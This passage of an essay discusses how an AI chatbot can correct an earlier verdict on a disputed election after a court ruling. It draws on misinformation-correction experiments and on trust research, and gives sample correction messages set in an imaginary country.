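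An insinuation is most likely to slip in when the chatbot describes the missing forms. Suppose it had written that forms were missing from 600 polling stations, "many of them in the president's home region". Even if that were true, many readers would conclude that Maran's supporters had hidden them. If floods turned out to have delayed the forms, the chatbot would have no false sentence to correct. It would do better to leave out the region unless it matters. If it does, the chatbot can state the suspicion openly, along with what evidence there is: "Tal's party suspects that officials withheld these forms, but it hasn't published evidence of that." This introduces some readers to the suspicion, but a court can at least address it directly.

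## How should an AI correct itself after the ruling?

If a chatbot told someone that an election was fair and a court later annulled it, the simplest correction is to tell that person about the annulment. This withdraws the earlier answer but doesn't explain what was wrong with the election. An experiment about a politician who resigned suggests that the missing explanation matters a great deal.

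### The senator who resigned

In *Displacing misinformation about events*, Nyhan and Reifler had 1,000 Americans read short news dispatches about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator who suddenly resigned. One group learned little more than that. Another group also read about the indictment of one of his biggest donors, unconfirmed reports that the donor had implicated Swensen in a bribery scandal, and an aide shredding documents.

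The remaining two groups read all of these rumors and then a correction. In one version, Swensen denied the rumors and produced a letter from prosecutors stating that he was not under investigation. The other version added that he had resigned because he was about to become president of a local university, which he couldn't announce until the current president stepped down. Everyone did word puzzles before rating him.

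| What people read | Belief that he took bribes or broke the law (1–5) | Opinion of him (1–6, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation only | 2.86 | 2.75 |
| Rumors | 3.65 | 2.17 |
| Rumors, then denial and letter | 3.41 | 2.36 |
| Rumors, then denial, letter and new job | 2.93 | 2.83 |

The denial and letter removed about 30% of the rumors' effect on belief in his guilt. Adding the new job as an explanation raised this to about 90%, and the remaining effect could have been due to chance. When Nyhan and Reifler weighted the answers to match the US population, the shares fell to about 22% and 76%. People who read the explanation remembered the story no better than the others, so better memory doesn't explain the difference.

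The explanation didn't clear Swensen completely. People who read it still thought, on average, that he was somewhat likely to have resigned because of an investigation, and nothing in the story ruled this out. The prestige of a university presidency may also have improved people's opinion of him, regardless of the scandal.

A perfect reasoner would do something similar, so this isn't necessarily another case of people preferring a complete story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one senator in ten takes bribes, and that those who do are ten times as likely to resign without warning. The resignation then raises the odds that Swensen takes bribes from 1:9 to 10:9, or 53%. If an honest senator is three times as likely as a corrupt one to be able to produce such a letter, the letter lowers the odds to 10:27, or 27%. This is still well above the original 10% because nothing else explains why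 he left.

The university job does explain his resignation. If he would have left for that job whether or not he took bribes, the resignation is no longer evidence against him. Only the letter still counts, and the odds that he took bribes fall to 1:27, a probability of about 4%. A bare denial leaves the resignation unexplained, so someone who stays suspicious after hearing one may be reasoning quite well.

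### What a ruling leaves unexplained

If the AI says only "The court annulled the result," its correction has the same weakness as Swensen's denial. A user who believed the election was fair learns that the result doesn't stand but not why, so she will probably supply her own reason, such as that officials cheated or the judges are biased. "The court annulled the result because it could not verify the forms from 412 polling stations" gives her the judges' reason.

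A ruling that upholds a result can also leave something unexplained, such as why the challenger's lead disappeared overnight. If the judges found that the big cities reported last, the chatbot should mention that finding.

A court's findings will often explain less than Swensen's new job did. Judges may annul an election because forms were unverified without establishing what happened to the forms. The chatbot shouldn't fill that gap with a guess such as "officials hid the forms." If nobody knows why the forms are missing, it should say so, even though the user may find that answer less convincing.

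### Order and repetition

It seems to matter little whether a correction begins with the false claim or with the fact. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared the two orders in four experiments on subjects such as climate change, alcohol and hypnotism, and found no difference on most measures.

The exceptions favor opposite formats. In one experiment, people who read the fact first more accurately estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but that result rests on a single question. In another, which tested 197 students one or three weeks after they read the corrections, starting with the false claim worked slightly better. Every format still lowered belief in the false claims after three weeks, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that getting corrections to the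 right people probably matters more than how they are arranged.

In their last experiment, students who read only corrections of false claims, with no true statements on the same topic, became more doubtful of true statements about it. The researchers suspect that this was a quirk of the test. But a chatbot that lists only what was wrong with its earlier answer might make a user doubt the parts that were right, so it should also say which facts are still correct.

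Experiments by Swire-Thompson's team found no clear advantage in leaving the false claim out of a correction to avoid making it more familiar. *Separate Effects of Correction Formats and News Source Trustworthiness on Beliefs* reports that restating a false claim before correcting it lowers belief in it more than giving only the true information. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) reports that people later recognized corrections most confidently when they contained both the false and the true version. This confident recognition was associated with lasting improvements in accuracy.

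Another reason for a chatbot to repeat its earlier answer is that the user may not remember it after several months. The chatbot should quote the answer from the conversation, not from the notes that some chatbots keep about their users. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) explains that software tends to drop hedges, sources and dates when it condenses a conversation into a note. The paper cites a study by Kwon in which 55% of the notes based on hearsay lost the signs of how reliable the claim was. A chatbot working from such a note might apologize for a flat "no" when it had answered "probably not."

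It may also help to repeat the correction later. The students in the three-week experiment believed the false claims more after three weeks than after one, which fits the usual pattern of belief regression. If people return to a false belief because they forget the correction, a reminder some weeks later should help more than a second notice on the same day, though none of these experiments tested this. The AI could give the reminder when the user next asks about the country's politics, particularly if a new election is approaching.

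### Explaining the mistake

Swensen's new job explained the event itself, but a chatbot that says "I relied on early news reports" explains only why it was wrong. There is little evidence that explaining an error this way weakens a false belief.

Connor Desai and Reimers, in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction*, tested whether a correction works better when it explains why the false claim was made. In their first experiment, 365 Americans read the warehouse fire story as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, while others also learned that the false claim came from an honest mistake or from a lie. All three corrections reduced use of the claim by about the same amount, and roughly a quarter of each group still used the claim while remembering that it had been wrong. A second experiment, with only about 20 people per group,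 also found no difference, either in the fire story or in a new one about a van crash. Both experiments could have missed a small benefit from the explanations.

People seem to like such explanations. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake. They asked them to choose between a bare "I'm sorry," an apology that explained the mistake, and one that expressed sympathy for the trouble it had caused. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favored sympathy when the chatbot had made a sexist assumption and had no clear preference when it had invented a source. The participants were judging a fictional user's conversation, so their choices show which apologies people find appropriate but not whether those apologies change anyone's beliefs.

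The chatbot should still explain its error honestly in a sentence or two, because users deserve to know whether the evidence changed or the chatbot was careless. But the explanation shouldn't replace what the court found.

A chatbot that corrects itself is also the source being discredited, a problem most correctors don't have. In *Don't believe them!*, Ecker and colleagues found that a direct correction worked better than exposing the source's conflict of interest, and that doing both worked best. But the more harshly a chatbot criticizes its own judgment, the less reason the user has to believe its correction. It can partly avoid this by linking to the court's ruling, so that she doesn't have to take its word for it.

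### What it costs to admit an error

Companies may hesitate to correct their chatbots openly for fear of losing users' trust. News organizations face the same choice. *The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, studied it with 2,862 Americans. Everyone saw a simulated Twitter feed with a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation story about a man who had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The broadcaster had retracted a similar real story. Participants then saw a second feed with the broadcaster's retraction, a message from someone else questioning the story, both, or neither.

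| What people saw in the second feed | Gain in accuracy (4-point scale) | Loss of trust in the broadcaster (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism from someone else | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| The broadcaster's retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Both, retraction first | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The broadcaster's retraction cut the share of people who thought the claim was accurate from 63% to 19%, while criticism from someone else cut it only to 53%. Part of that gap comes from the wording, because the broadcaster admitted its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only raised questions about the story.

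Trust fell only slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. But admitting the error before the critic spoke did not measurably protect the broadcaster, and retracting after the criticism reduced trust in it more than the criticism alone did. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore be tempted to update its chatbot quietly.

The 2025 preprint on spoken news reports, *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it*, found that sources who corrected themselves lost no trust. This may not conflict with the small loss that Freitag's team found, since a simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that small. Freitag's team had a large sample and also measured trust before the retraction, which makes small changes easier to detect. But most of their participants were unfamiliar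 with the Canadian broadcaster, and the team measured trust only once after the retraction. Neither experiment shows what happens to trust in a source that people use every day.

In Sen and Lee's study, participants chatted with a chatbot about their day and their favorite food before it made a false health claim. Those who then heard the correction from the same chatbot rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 when a web page or a second chatbot made the correction. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One who heard the correction from the second chatbot suspected that the first had been friendly to cover up a lie.

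Sen and Lee's experiment shows that users trust a chatbot more when it admits a mistake than when someone else exposes it. They also conclude that self-correction did not damage the chatbot's credibility, but their design can't establish that, because they measured trust only at the end and everyone learned about the error. The chatbot might have kept more trust if nobody had mentioned the mistake. After a disputed election, however, users who follow the news will hear about the ruling anyway, so for them the relevant comparison is between admission and exposure.

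Losing some trust can also be a good thing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong only 21%. When they didn't learn the answers, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right one (38%).

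People in that study could tell a good adviser from a bad one only if somebody told them how its advice had turned out. A chatbot that never mentions its overturned verdicts may keep trust that it hasn't earned. But one overturned verdict is weak evidence of how reliable a chatbot is, so a company could give users better evidence by publishing how many of its chatbot's early verdicts courts later upheld.

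### A sample correction

In Velmora, the imaginary country whose President Maran won by 210,000 votes, suppose that a user received the plain verdict on 20 May. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 28 June. She opens the chatbot again on 3 September, and it tells her:

> On 20 May you asked me whether President Maran stole the election. I answered, "No. Maran won by 210,000 votes, and the forms that Tal disputes affect only about 9,000." I no longer stand by that answer. On 28 June the Constitutional Court annulled the election because the electoral commission couldn't produce signed results forms for 412 polling stations, which reported about 230,000 votes, more than Maran's lead. The court did not find that Maran or anyone else altered the totals, and it did not declare Joren Tal the winner. It agreed with the commission that the differences in the forms Tal published were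 copying errors. The commission says floods destroyed the missing forms, while Tal's party says officials withheld them. Without the forms, nobody can be sure who won in May. Velmora will vote again on 18 October. My answer changed partly because the court could demand records that weren't public in May. But I should also have told you then that the commission had not published the forms from 600 polling stations, instead of giving you a flat no. Here is the court's judgment. If you had other reasons for thinking the election was fair, I can go through them with you.

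Nobody has tested this wording. The reason for the annulment comes in the first paragraph because some users will stop reading there. It also explains how the old answer's figure of 9,000 votes could be correct and the result still be annulled, which might otherwise puzzle her, since the case depended on different forms.

The second paragraph is meant to keep her from reading the annulment as proof that Maran stole the election. It also identifies which part of the earlier answer still holds.

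The closing offer borrows from the conspiracy experiments, in which a chatbot went through people's claims one by one, which is possible in a conversation but not in a notice.

A user who received the provisional answer in May needs a different message. In that answer, the chatbot warned of this kind of annulment, so it has nothing to apologize for. It should report the ruling and the reason for it, and say whether its estimate has changed.

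### When the court may not be independent

Now suppose the dispute had gone differently. Tal published results forms from 9,000 of the 12,000 polling stations, and they showed him well ahead. The chatbot answered in May that officials had probably altered the count. In June the court upheld Maran's victory without publishing any forms. The chatbot should report that ruling, but it has little reason to adopt it:

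> On 20 May you asked me whether President Maran stole the election. I answered that officials had probably altered the count, because the forms that Joren Tal had published from 9,000 polling stations showed him well ahead. On 28 June the Constitutional Court ruled that Maran won. The ruling is final under Velmoran law, and she remains president. I haven't changed my answer about the count. The court didn't publish the commission's forms or explain what was wrong with Tal's. Maran appointed all nine judges, and the court has never ruled against a sitting president. None of this proves the ruling wrong, but it makes the ruling weak evidence of who got more votes. I would change my answer if the commission published its forms and independent experts found them genuine, or if such experts found that Tal's were forged.

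This message separates the ruling's legal effect from its value as evidence. A user in Velmora may need to know who holds power and what the law now requires of her, whatever she thinks of the judges. The last paragraph matters because a chatbot that rejects a ruling should make clear what would change its mind. If it doesn't, it appears to be holding on to an error, and it may in fact be doing so.

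A company could easily abuse this option. If its chatbot may set aside any ruling from a court it considers biased, the company never has to admit that an early verdict was wrong. Before the court rules, the company should publish the criteria it will use to judge the court. These could include who can remove the judges, as well as the court's record and its openness about evidence. The company should apply the same criteria to rulings that agree with the chatbot. If Maran's judges had upheld her victory after the chatbot called the election fair, their ruling would be no better as evidence, and the chatbot shouldn't cite it as proof that it had been right.
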